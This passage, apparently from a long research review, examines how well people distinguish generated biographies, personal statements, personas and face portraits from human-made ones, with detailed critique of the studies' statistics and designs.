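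Family words and first-person pronouns mislead readers because they don't help distinguish generated profiles from real ones. A model trained on thousands of host profiles mentions spouses and children about as often as the hosts do, but a reader may reason that a machine has no wife or childhood to mention.

Mistaken ideas explain only part of the low scores. Participants would have scored only about seven points higher by following the rule described earlier, which relies on nonsense and repetition alone. The larger problem was that few texts had obvious faults. The rule uses labels from readers who called 13.6% of the generated texts nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of the human ones. In one faulty text, generated by GPT-2, a host in Vermont loves "the snow that we get to ski during the summer".

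### Choosing the texts that sound most human

If readers make the same mistakes, a program can learn to predict them. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers on the participants' judgments, which predicted individual answers with about 58% accuracy. They then generated many new texts for each site and kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human. In three further experiments, new participants judged a sample of the selected texts alongside ordinary generated texts and human-written ones.

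Participants judged 51.7% of the human texts and 51.6% of the ordinary generated texts to be human-written, so they did not distinguish the two. They judged 65.7% of the selected generated texts to be human-written, a case of hyperrealism in text with a d′ of about −0.36. On the job platform, they judged 71% of the selected texts to be human-written.

One of the selected job profiles describes a mother of three and grandmother of two who has lived in Iowa all her life, loves to tell stories and is "a master at none" of the things she does. A client looking for a freelancer learns little from this, but it is full of first-person language and references to family.

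Jakesch and colleagues describe the selected texts as "more human than human", but they compared the best fifth of the generated texts with unselected human texts. Human texts chosen in the same way would presumably have scored higher too. The experiment does show that a scammer could gain about 14 percentage points by discarding four texts out of five, even with models as old as these.

### Text that a machine has only polished

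Many real people now write a draft and have a chat assistant improve it. Joos and colleagues tested this on LinkedIn posts with two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Gemma 3. Participants judged 67% of the human posts correctly but only 43% of those a model had altered, with every "don't know" counted as an error. When in doubt, they tended to assume that a person had written the post.

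More detailed instructions to the model made its changes to posts easier to notice, even when the instructions included not sounding like AI. They also made readers rate the posts as more trustworthy and transparent. The largest effect on these ratings came from a prompt to add an idea the original post did not contain. In a biography, the added idea could be an achievement the subject never had.

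### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

Mark Louie Ramos's systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, covers 30 studies of text, images and voices, published in 2025 and 2026. Some studies contributed two results, so the review has 34 estimates of accuracy, 24 of them for text.

Only two of the 24 text estimates had a confidence interval entirely above 50%. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written short narratives 66% of the time. In the other, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no such warning. All three estimates for voices and three of the seven for images were clearly above 50%. Ramos concludes that people generally do not distinguish generated content from human content reliably better than chance.

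The count of two out of 24 understates how well readers did, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had made a single judgment. The effect is greatest for *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which two raters judged 100 personal statements each and were right 97% and 99% of the time. With a sample size of two, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to nearly 100%, so the result does not count as better than chance. But the interval for the less accurate rater alone, based on 100 judgments, is 92% to 99%.

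An interval based only on judgments has the opposite weakness because it ignores differences between raters. The mixed models described earlier handle both problems, but most of the studies reported only overall percentages, so Ramos could not have fitted one.

Ramos judged the studies too different to calculate a pooled effect. This is reasonable, since an average over radiology reports, poems and phishing messages would mean little. But the review relies on counting results, which treats a study too small to detect any ability as evidence that there was none. It also sorts studies by their researchers' conclusions, so the 17 whose researchers doubted people's ability include one in which six raters scored 67%.

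Ramos gives an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by sample size, for texts that readers use to judge someone's competence, such as application statements, essays and manuscripts. Goodman and colleagues' two raters make up about 1% of the people in that average.

The search was also narrow. Ramos searched only Scopus, which may miss preprints and some computer science publications. Ramos screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records in order of relevance and stopped when the last 100 had produced nothing suitable. The conclusion could therefore change if studies by computer scientists, who often recruit raters familiar with language models, give different results.

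### Admissions essays

Personal statements for university and medical training resemble profile biographies, but they are much longer and tell a story. They are useful for these tests because admissions offices hold statements from before chat assistants existed.

In *Death of the Personal Statement* (2025), 17 people who read medical school applications made 325 judgments about 309 essays. The human essays dated from 2019, and ChatGPT wrote its versions from summaries of them, so both sets described similar lives. The readers were right 56% of the time. Ramos's method gives an interval of about 34% to 76%, while counting all 325 judgments gives about 51% to 61%. The readers could probably tell the essays apart slightly better than chance.

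They were also more likely to credit a person with the essays they rated highly, which misled them because they gave the generated essays a higher average rating than the human ones (5.02 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale). The detection program ZeroGPT was right 91% of the time, so the generated essays did differ from the human ones. The researchers still consider its false-alarm rate too high for admissions.

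Eight spine surgeons and trainees could not pick out the fellowship applications written by ChatGPT, but they had only nine statements to judge. The study therefore provides at most 72 judgments and could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. *Artificial intelligence generated personal statements are difficult to distinguish* (Aubrey, Liefeld and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difficulty among directors of general surgery programmes.

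Goodman and colleagues' two raters did far better. They read statements for a physical therapy programme, 50 from applicants in 2021–2022 and 50 by Google's Gemini. One rater made three mistakes and the other made one. Their agreement (a kappa of 0.92) implies that they disagreed on four statements, so no statement misled them both.

### What could explain the high scores

The small number of raters doesn't explain Goodman and colleagues' result. A guesser would almost never get 97 out of 100 right, and other small panels did badly. In *Re-evaluating the role of personal statements in pediatric residency admissions*, four faculty members judged whether statements were written by ChatGPT or by people and were right 59% of the time. Results from small panels do vary more, because one or two unusually good readers can determine the score.

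Repetition among the generated statements is a more likely explanation. A model that writes 50 applications to the same programme tends to reuse openings, structures and phrases. A rater who notices the pattern in a few statements can recognise the rest without finding any fault in them. In the medical school trial, ChatGPT worked from a different person's story each time and each reader saw only about 19 essays, so there was less repetition to notice.

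If this explanation is right, raters should improve as they read more, but the evidence is mixed. Four internal medicine faculty who read 100 residency statements each, half of them written by GPT-4 with a single prompt, were right 75% of the time and improved by about three points with every ten statements. Lum, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Fool Residency Selection Committees?*, found no improvement among orthopaedic faculty who read 45 statements.

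Lum and colleagues found that recognition depended heavily on the generator. ChatGPT and Google's Bard received the same 15 real statements and instructions. The same faculty judged both sets of results, recognising 90% of Bard's statements as generated but only 44% of ChatGPT's.

The faculty called 44% of ChatGPT's statements generated but only 12% of the real ones, so the paper overstates their failure when it describes them as deceived by ChatGPT 56% of the time. The two rates give a d′ of about 1.0, roughly ten times that of the Airbnb readers. The faculty were reluctant to accuse applicants of using AI, which is reasonable because their suspicion could lose someone a place.

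Familiarity with language models may also matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that people who use the models daily for writing can identify generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, recruited such people to find the upper limit of human ability. Their 19 annotators were researchers or practitioners who worked with language models and judged texts in their native languages. Average accuracy was 87.6% over 16 datasets and 97% to 98% on Chinese student essays.

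These scores are not directly comparable with 52% or 56%. Most of the annotators judged pairs, and under the standard model 87.6% with pairs corresponds to about 79% with single texts. Many annotators also saw labelled examples first, and most judged hundreds of texts by the same few generators. The study therefore can't show how much of their success came from years of experience rather than from learning the patterns in those generators' texts.

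### Invented users

Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, tested whether people could tell human-written personas from generated ones. Personas are fictional users that software designers invent to keep a product's audience in mind. They read much like profiles, with a name, age, occupation, background and a few personal details. Ten specialists in human-computer interaction each wrote one without AI help, and GPT-4o wrote another ten. Since all the personas were fictional, the test concerned only who had written the text.

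The 54 participants read all 20 personas in random order. For each, they rated on separate seven-point scales how strongly they agreed that a person had written it and that an AI had. They gave higher "human" ratings to the specialists' personas and higher "AI" ratings to GPT-4o's. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .003 and p = .002), with medium effect sizes (r of about 0.4). As a group, participants therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, but these ratings don't give a percentage of correct answers.

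Participants could have told the two sets apart by their contents, without paying attention to the prose. The people in GPT-4o's set were all between 27 and 50 and had office jobs such as product manager, data analyst or chief executive. Men and women strictly alternated. The people in the specialists' set were between 10 and 72 and included a firefighter, a gardener, a schoolchild and several retirees.

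GPT-4o had also drafted all ten personas in a single answer, then expanded them one at a time with the same prompt. One participant noticed phrases such as "deep-seated" recurring across several personas and correctly attributed them to an AI. Others pointed to "honed" and "permeating", or to people whose hobbies were extensions of their jobs, such as reading the biographies of business leaders. Readers who see only one profile can't compare it with others, so the result is little evidence of how well they would judge it.

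Long or bookish words wrongly made Jakesch and colleagues' participants suspicious, but they were useful clues to GPT-4o's text. The likely reason is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned to copy the users of a particular site, while GPT-4o wrote in its own polished style. How useful a cue is therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and advice based on one generation of models may mislead people reading text from the next.

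Grammar also misled some of Lazik and colleagues' participants. The researchers had corrected the specialists' spelling so that mistakes wouldn't reveal which texts people had written. Some participants still found errors and took them as a sign of a human writer, while one wrote that a specialist's persona had too many errors to be human. Participants rated GPT-4o's personas as clearer, more consistent and more informative than the specialists', but also more stereotypical. They found both sets equally believable, so a text can describe a plausible person and still look machine-written.

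### Short texts and set formulas

Loth and colleagues tested fragments of news from six models, ranging from GPT-4o to open models with 7 billion parameters. Average ratings did not differ significantly between the six models (p = .09) or between human and machine writing (p = .38). They conclude that even small models can write text that people cannot distinguish from human writing.

The evidence for this is weaker than expected from a study with 1,054 participants, because so few of the texts were human-written. The paper's figures also conflict. Each participant is supposed to have judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318. The study suggests that readers of short fragments notice little difference between small and large models, though all six models are now old.

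Short texts give readers few opportunities to find a mistake. If every sentence offers an equally strong and independent clue, sensitivity grows with the square root of the length, so a reader who is right 52% of the time with 60 words would be right about 56% of the time with 600. Accuracy therefore improves slowly with length, unless the reader knows what to look for. Jakesch and colleagues found no effect of length on accuracy, but their texts ranged only from 30 to 90 words.

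Even an expert can do badly with very short texts. The Arabic annotator in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* judged 900 tweets in four dialects and was right 50.1% of the time. They called 43% of the generated tweets and 36% of the real ones machine-written, a d′ of about 0.2. Length is not the only possible reason, because the tweets appeared one at a time and most of the study's other texts appeared in pairs.

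Genre matters because human writers sound alike when they follow a fixed formula. In the same study, two Vietnamese tests used pairs of texts, and accuracy was 80.3% for news but only 50.7% for Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's style is uniform, and language models are trained on a great deal of its text. Job histories are similarly formulaic, which may be why recruiters often failed to prefer real CVs to scrambled ones.

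Personal statements leave more room for individual writing than short biographies do. In Lum and colleagues' study, faculty gave ChatGPT's statements about the same marks as real ones for grammar, organisation and English, but lower marks for originality, personal interests and career goals. A 60-word biography may show no originality, personal interests or career goals even when it describes a real person.

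A professional biography mostly lists experience, qualifications and skills, and a model can fill in that list as well as a person can. One of Jakesch and colleagues' GPT-3 profiles describes Gary, who has spent over 30 years in computers and electronics, holds two degrees and is a registered professional engineer in Texas. Nothing in the wording shows that Gary was invented, so a suspicious client would have to check the Texas register of engineers.

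## Can people recognise generated portraits?

People score close to chance on most short generated biographies, but their scores on generated portraits vary widely. Participants in two recent experiments with faces made by ChatGPT were right 43% and 85% of the time. Results from earlier studies vary less, partly because most used the same generator, StyleGAN2.

### StyleGAN2 faces, 2021 to 2023

In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, published in 2021, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw 1,000 pairs of faces, each with one real and one generated face. The photographs came from a collection of frontal portraits made for face-recognition research. Half of the generated faces came from StyleGAN2, and half from an older program that cuts up seven to ten similar faces and stitches the pieces into a new one. Workers were right 49.1% of the time with the whole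 picture, and 49.7% of the time both when the researchers cut away everything except the face and when they added artificial sunlight.

The researchers conclude from the 49.1% that people tend to mistake generated faces for real ones. This conclusion relies on a one-sided test (p = 0.033), and a two-sided test would give p of about 0.07.

Some of the workers may have been guessing. In a fourth experiment, 66 workers judged whether two pictures showed the same person. They answered "same" for 50.3% of the pairs that showed one person and 52.2% of the pairs that showed two different real people. People who look carefully normally do better than chance at this task, though the researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of recognising strangers. The results of the first experiment also look like guessing. Accuracy varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points,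 close to the roughly 15 expected from random guessing.

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, showed 315 people 128 faces each. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, and the real ones came from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the photographs used to train StyleGAN2. Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces were equally represented. Participants were right 48.2% of the time.

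Another 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the generated ones 7.7% higher on average. Lancaster University's headline was *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, but the difference is small, about 0.3 of a point if the real faces averaged about 4. The raters also saw the faces without a name, a biography or a request for money.

The overall score of 48.2% combines different results for different groups of faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data by race in *AI Hyperrealism*, then ran a new experiment with only the White faces. Their 124 participants were White Americans aged 18 to 50. Each judged 50 generated faces and 50 photographs, one at a time, and rated their confidence after every answer.

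| Faces | Generated faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|
| White, Nightingale and Farid's participants | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Not White, Nightingale and Farid's participants | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White, Miller and colleagues' participants | 65.9% | 51.1% |

Nightingale and Farid's participants were therefore right about 41% of the time with White faces and 50% with other faces. A quarter of the faces were White, so overall accuracy was about 48%. With White faces, d′ was −0.59 in the older data and −0.49 in the new experiment. These negative values indicate hyperrealism, which Kramer and colleagues later also found with ChatGPT.

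In the new experiment, the three faces that participants most often judged real were all generated, and 93% of the people who saw one of them judged it real. Four of the five faces that participants most often judged generated were photographs of real people. Participants who accepted more generated faces as real also tended to be more confident about those faces (a correlation of 0.39).

### Why a generated face can look more real than a photograph

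Miller and colleagues explain hyperrealism with face-space theory, which describes how people tell faces apart. It treats each face as a point in a many-dimensional space with the average face at the centre. Most real faces lie fairly close to the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. A generative adversarial network learns the most common patterns in its training photographs, so its faces should cluster even more tightly around the centre. Average faces tend to look familiar and attractive, and people find them hard to remember.

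The training photographs could also explain why the effect appeared only with White faces. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, so the generator had more chances to learn what is typical of White faces than of faces from any other group.

To test the first part of this explanation, the researchers had 610 other people rate the same White faces. These participants did not know that some of the faces were generated, and the researchers excluded 44 who guessed it. Each person rated one of 14 qualities, such as how symmetrical or familiar the faces looked. The researchers compared the ratings with the earlier judgments of which faces were real.

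| Quality | How the generated faces differed | How participants in the first experiment used it |
|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | More so | Took it as a sign of a real face, and were misled |
| Familiar | More so | Took it as a sign of a real face, and were misled |
| Memorable | Less so | Took it as a sign of a generated face, and were misled |
| Attractive | More so | Took it as a sign of a generated face, correctly |
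| Symmetrical | More so | Took it as a sign of a generated face, correctly |
| Consistent lighting | More so | Took it as a sign of a generated face, correctly |
| Average-looking | More so | Made little use of it |

The misleading qualities had a larger combined effect than the helpful ones, mostly because of facial proportions. Smooth skin made participants strongly suspect that a face was generated, but it hardly distinguished generated faces from real ones. Some of the effect remained after the researchers accounted for all 14 qualities, so other features must also contribute.

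A program given only the ratings classified the faces as real or generated with 94% accuracy, so StyleGAN2 faces differ from photographs in ways that people can see. However, the program used averages over about 20 raters for each quality, and a single viewer's impression is much less reliable.

The evidence for the explanation's claim about average faces is stronger than the evidence for its claim about training data. Raters found the generated faces more average, more familiar and less memorable, as the theory predicts. Nobody has tested whether a generator trained on equal numbers of faces from each group would make them all equally convincing, although Miller and colleagues suggest the experiment. Miller and colleagues did rule out the possibility that screening explains why only the White faces were hyperreal, because Nightingale and Farid applied the same rule to every group when they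 removed generated faces with obvious flaws.

Hyperrealism was probably not limited to White faces in Kramer and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT generated faces to match 96 photographs, divided equally among Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. On average, participants accepted about 72% of the generated faces as real, compared with 58% of all the photographs. Even if they had accepted every White generated face, they would still have accepted 63% of the others. The make-up of ChatGPT's training data is not public.

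A memory experiment gives some independent support to the idea that generated faces look familiar. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) asked 54 people to rate the attractiveness of 32 faces, half of them generated. Participants rated the generated faces about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They then saw pairs of faces and chose the one they had seen before. When a pair had one real and one generated face, they were right 79.8% of the time if they had seen the generated face but only 58.2% if they had seen the real one. They therefore chose the generated face in about 61% of these pairs, although it was the right answer in only half. When both faces were generated, they were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% when both were real. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that generated faces look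 familiar and are hard to remember.

Although these generated faces looked familiar, they did not pass as real. When the same participants later judged which faces were generated, they were right about 65% of the time for both real and generated faces, with no bias towards either answer. Sulimani and colleagues suggest two reasons. The generated faces came from a commercial website and may have contained clues that those in earlier studies lacked, and participants had already seen every face twice. The real faces also came from a different source, a research database. The researchers cropped all the pictures to a grey oval, which should have hidden most differences between the sources, but perhaps not differences in skin texture. Two-thirds of the participants mentioned texture in explaining their answers.

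### What brain scans add

In October 2026, University of Florida researchers published a brain-imaging study of hyperrealism, which the university describes in *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*. They showed 80 faces, half of them generated, to 126 people aged 18 to 89, who rated how real each face was while in a scanner. Younger and older adults both rated the generated faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in older adults.

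The researchers focused on the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice important or suspicious things. It was less active when participants looked at generated faces, and the reduction was related to how real they found those faces. Natalie Ebner, who led the study, suggests that people miss a warning signal they would otherwise receive.

The scans are compatible with that explanation but do not establish it. Low activity in the region might make people accept a face, or a face that looks typical might both attract less attention and seem real. Separating these possibilities would require an experiment that changes the activity or how typical the faces look. The scans don't explain the age difference either, because activity in the region did not differ significantly between younger and older adults. Ebner also shares Miller and colleagues' view that generated faces seem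 real because they resemble an average of many faces. The evidence for this comes more from ratings like Miller and colleagues' than from the scans.

### Two experiments with ChatGPT faces

Participants were right 43% of the time in Kramer and colleagues' experiment with fictional faces and 85.2% of the time in Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, although the two experiments had similar designs. In both, participants saw one portrait at a time and said whether it was real or generated. Half of the portraits were real photographs from FFHQ, and there was no time limit. Kim, Kim and colleagues later used the answers from Kim and Kim's experiment as their human baseline for vision-language models.

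Kramer and colleagues' figure of 20% for ChatGPT faces recognised as generated is a statistical model's estimate for a typical participant and a typical face. Their other results imply a simple average of about 28%. The table uses simple averages for both experiments.

| | Kramer and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110, paid, from an online research panel | 1,664, unpaid, through online communities and social media |
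| Devices | No phones | 80% used phones |
| Generators | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 |
| How they made the faces | ChatGPT saw a photograph and made a new person in the same setting | The generator saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and then followed the prompt |
| Changes afterwards | Colour, brightness, contrast and blur matched to the photograph by hand | A white patch in the corner of every picture, including the photographs |
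| Practice with correct answers | None | Four portraits |
| Faces judged by each person | 96, plus four attention checks | 20 |
| ChatGPT faces recognised as generated | About 28% | About 80% |
| Photographs recognised as real | 58% | About 86% |

The source of the photographs can't explain the gap, since both teams used FFHQ, although they chose different pictures from it. Phone use can't explain the high scores either, because phone users in Kim and Kim's experiment did 3.65 percentage points worse than computer users. Participants chose their own device, so that difference may partly reflect who they were.

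In Kim and Kim's study, phone users recognised 88.3% of Imagen 3's portraits and 79.9% of ChatGPT's. Including Imagen 3 raised the overall score by a few points, but the 52-point gap in the table covers only ChatGPT faces. The two teams may have used different versions of ChatGPT's image generator. Kramer and colleagues describe theirs as DALL·E, a separate model to which ChatGPT passes the request, while Kim and Kim used the image generation built into ChatGPT-4o.

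Kim and Kim's participants chose to play a game that gave them a score and a title at the end, so they may have been more interested in generated images than most people. But two other online quizzes also attracted volunteers, and their participants were right only 54% and 62% of the time. Self-selection may have raised Kim and Kim's scores, but it doesn't usually produce scores near 85%.

The remaining explanations are guesses, because nobody has varied one feature while keeping the rest the same. The most plausible one is editing. ChatGPT's pictures were of uniformly high quality, while the FFHQ photographs varied in lighting and blur, so Kramer and colleagues adjusted each generated picture to resemble its photograph. Kim and Kim did not. Among their phone users, those who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than others of the same age and sex who used the same other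 cues, and those who looked for a painted appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Matching the blur and contrast would have weakened both clues. A simple test would be to show the original ChatGPT pictures to one group and the adjusted versions to a similar group.

How a portrait is generated may also matter. A generator that works from a written prompt loses any detail the prompt leaves out, such as the uneven light of a particular snapshot.

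Practice could have helped Kim and Kim's participants, who saw the correct answers for two real portraits and one from each generator before they started. Four examples may be enough to show someone what a ChatGPT portrait tends to look like. Separate research, including *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, examines whether longer training works.

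Kramer and colleagues told their participants that a few obviously computer-generated pictures would appear as attention checks. This may have worked against the participants, because someone who then saw distorted faces may have concluded that all the generated ones would look like that. The participants did lean towards answering "real photo" (c = 0.51), and they accepted the photographs as real more often than Nightingale and Farid's participants had accepted the same ones (58% against 51%).

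These participants were not answering at random. They tended to doubt largely the same photographs as Nightingale and Farid's participants (a correlation of 0.66). Their low score and the high score in the other experiment are both too far from 50% to be due to chance, so each applies to a particular set of pictures under particular conditions. Kim and Kim present their result as a snapshot. They say that people may be getting used to generated images, but that only repeated measurements could show this.

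### Faces the viewer already knows

Some fake profiles use the face of a real person, often a celebrity. Kramer and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each celebrity, to test whether knowing a person helps people tell real pictures of them from generated ones. Participants correctly identified an estimated 59% of real photographs of the least familiar celebrities and 79% of the most familiar. For generated pictures, the share correctly identified fell slightly with familiarity, from 34% to 29%. Familiarity mostly made people more likely to believe that any picture of the person was real, perhaps because they had seen the face look different in many photographs.

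Reference photographs helped more, as long as participants knew they were real. With a labelled photograph on each side, participants recognised an estimated 56% of generated pictures, compared with 32% without. Another 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures of one celebrity and decided which was generated, if any. They were right 41% of the time. Half of the sets contained only real photographs, so always answering "all real" would have scored 50%. Kramer and colleagues' chance level of 25%, based on the four possible answers, is therefore too low a baseline.

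Participants still had some ability to find the generated picture, which they identified 33% of the time. In half of the sets containing only real pictures, they wrongly picked one as generated. If they had picked a picture equally often in the other sets, but at random, they would have found the generated one about 17% of the time.

### Portraits and other pictures

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested people on a public website. Between February and June 2024, 37,568 participants gave 539,749 answers about 149 photographs and 450 generated pictures of people. The generated pictures came from the diffusion models Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs. These averages exclude 68 generated pictures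 and four photographs that participants identified correctly more than 90% of the time, so accuracy across all the pictures was higher.

| What the picture shows | Generated pictures recognised | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One person, close up | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

The close-up portraits were the hardest to judge as real or generated. They usually have a blurred background and a simple pose, so the generator has fewer chances to make a mistake. Many real portraits are also retouched, which makes them look more like generated ones.

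Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with scene complexity, but the rise is not steady. Participants recognised generated candid groups, the most complex scenes, hardly more often than generated portraits. Averages also understate how convincing the best portraits were. About 16% of generated portraits were among the hardest tenth of pictures, compared with 3% of posed groups. Leaving out the easiest pictures probably also narrowed the difference in accuracy between portraits and other scenes, since many of the obvious failures were not portraits.

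Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, analysed about 287,000 judgments from Microsoft's online quiz. The more than 12,500 participants were right 62% of the time, and did best on human portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. This is compatible with the result from Kamali and colleagues, who used only pictures of people. A portrait may be harder to judge than a group photograph and still easier than a hillside, where viewers have no hands, teeth or eyes to check and an oddly shaped rock doesn't stand out.

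People find generated pictures hardest to recognise when researchers have selected them for realism. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Adrien Pavão selected photographs whose captions began with "a man" or "a woman", removed obvious celebrities, and gave the captions to Midjourney v7. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures, 165 people were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 51.8% of the generated pictures and 55.8% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.2.

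With a standard error of about one point, this score is above chance, so the title is a little too strong. Accuracy ranged from 26% for the most deceptive picture to 87% for the easiest. The participants came largely through personal and professional networks, and Pavão thinks they knew more about AI than most people, which makes the low score more striking. Kim and Kim's participants did well with portraits made in July 2025, so people don't always score low on portraits from recent generators.

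### How long people look

Kamali and colleagues provide the best evidence on viewing time because they randomly assigned it. Participants saw the first five pictures without a time limit, then saw each later picture for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or for as long as they wanted.

| Viewing time | Generated pictures recognised | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% |
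| 10 seconds | 80% | about the same |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about the same |

Looking longer helps people find flaws in generated pictures, but after a few seconds it gives them no more reason to trust a real photograph. Kamali and colleagues labelled the flaws in the harder pictures and found that extra viewing time improved accuracy most, by 18%, when objects could not work as shown, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Accuracy improved by 11% for pictures with distorted bodies and for those with an artificial, glossy style. For one picture, accuracy rose from 27% after one second to 70% after 20. Plain headshots contain few objects, so extra time may help less with them than with holiday snapshots.

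Kamali and colleagues also report that the share of generated pictures "identified below random chance" was 43% at one second and 17% at 20 seconds. The first figure can't mean that 43% of the pictures scored under 50%, because the others would then have had to average at least 89% for the overall score to reach 72%. Elsewhere, the researchers say that results for these pictures were consistent with guessing, which is more plausible.

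*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* also reports that slower answers were more accurate, but its participants set their own pace. They took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and correct answers became more common than wrong ones only after about 15 seconds. Slower participants may have been more careful people, so the result doesn't show that a given person would improve by taking longer.

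Across these studies, the choice of pictures matters more than viewing time. Kim and Kim's phone users took about three seconds per generated portrait and recognised most of them, while Pavão's participants took more than twice as long and performed close to chance.

### What hand-picking adds

A person who wants one convincing portrait can generate many and keep the best. Kamali and colleagues had done this themselves, keeping 450 of more than 3,000 pictures, about one in seven. To measure how much selection helps, they took 39 of the 450, chosen to cover the whole range from hard to easy, and had the same generators make at least 11 new versions of each from the same prompt. Participants judged all 482 new pictures on the website, without any selection by the researchers.

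The hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. The gap was largest for the most convincing originals. Accuracy on the new versions was 31 percentage points higher where participants had recognised the original only 30% to 50% of the time, but 4 points higher where they had recognised it more than 80% of the time. Selection also made a larger difference for Firefly (19 points) and Stable Diffusion (17) than for Midjourney (8).

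These figures are only a rough guide to what selection adds on average. The researchers chose the 39 pictures by how well participants had done on them, so very hard pictures are more common among them than among the 450. Most of the people who judged the new versions also took part later, and they may have compared each picture with a weaker set of fakes.

The prompt also affected how easily people recognised a generated picture. If a picture was hard to recognise, new versions made from the same prompt tended to be hard too. The correlation between accuracy on the original and average accuracy on its new versions was 0.53. A prompt for a staff portrait of a blonde American lecturer repeatedly produced convincing pictures, while one for a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers repeatedly produced obvious fakes. The staff portrait is much closer to what a professional profile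 needs.

In 21 of the 39 cases, the most convincing new version was at least as hard to recognise as the picture the researchers had picked by eye. A scammer who generates a dozen headshots from a suitable prompt will often have one as good as a carefully selected picture, but still has to work out which one it is. Kamali and colleagues see this selection step as a bottleneck to making convincing pictures by the thousand. It is much less of an obstacle for someone who needs one face for one profile.

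## Does seeing a whole profile make judgment easier?

A whole profile gives people more chances to spot a mistake than a headshot or biography alone, and its parts can contradict each other, as when a face looks too young for the job history. But most of the extra material looks ordinary even in a fake, which may reassure people that the profile is real.

Adding a biography to a portrait could help or hurt a rater. Suppose the two give independent clues. A rater who weighs them perfectly has a combined sensitivity equal to the square root of the sum of the two squared d′ values. If the portrait has a d′ of 0.2, as for Pavão's hand-picked pictures, and the biography has a d′ of 0.1, as for Jakesch and colleagues' Airbnb texts, the combined d′ is 0.22, so the biography adds almost nothing. Now suppose an obvious flaw gives the portrait a d′ of 2. A rater who relies on the portrait alone is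 right 84% of the time, while one who gives the biography equal weight has a d′ of about 1.5 and is right 77% of the time. These calculations leave out contradictions between the portrait and the biography, which would be an additional clue.

### A portrait, a name and one post

In *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (2022), Rossi, Mukkamala and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of profiles that combined a generated face with generated text. They imitated a Twitter feed in which each entry had a portrait, a name, a handle and one post about the war in Ukraine.

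The nine generated profiles had faces made by StyleGAN, names and handles from a simple script, and news summaries written by GPT-3 as posts. The nine real profiles belonged mainly to verified journalists, celebrities, pundits and politicians, but the researchers left out the best-known. Every profile showed a white man with a common English name, so that race, gender and apparent nationality would not affect the answers.

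In May 2022, 375 people in the United States each labelled four of the 18 profiles "bot" or "human". They correctly labelled 18.2% of the generated profiles and 79.7% of the genuine ones, or 48.9% overall.

Participants called about 81% of the profiles human (82% of the generated ones and 80% of the genuine ones), rather than the half expected from coin tosses. Because there were nine profiles of each kind, this habit alone keeps average accuracy near 50%, as coin tosses would. If only one profile in ten had been generated, the same habit would have given an accuracy of about 74%, even though participants would have been no better at detecting fakes.

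The two rates give a d′ of about −0.08 and a response bias (c) of about 0.87, nearly the same bias as for the SynthPAI comments. If the judgments were independent, the 90% interval for d′ would run from about −0.20 to 0.05, within the ±0.3 margin that *BEAGLE* used. This is good evidence that participants could hardly tell which of these 18 profiles were generated. It is weaker evidence about generated profiles in general, since the study included only nine, all on one topic.

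Rossi and colleagues write that participants saw the generated profiles as more likely to be human than the genuine ones. The gap is two percentage points, about the size of the sampling error, so it is not evidence of hyperrealism.

People who judged StyleGAN2 faces or GPT-3 biographies without the rest of a profile also scored close to 50%, but they answered "real" or "human" only slightly more than half the time. The extra material in the feed may have made people more trusting but no more accurate. The comparison is loose because the studies recruited different people, and Rossi and colleagues asked about "bots", a word that may suggest something cruder than a generated face.

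Participants did not seem to realise how badly they were doing, as 83% agreed afterwards that the task was easy. They also rated how likely each account was to be a bot, averaging 3.19 out of 5 for generated profiles and 3.26 for genuine ones. Both averages lean slightly towards "bot", which is odd because participants had labelled four out of five profiles human. Some may have used the scale to rate how sure they were of their answers.

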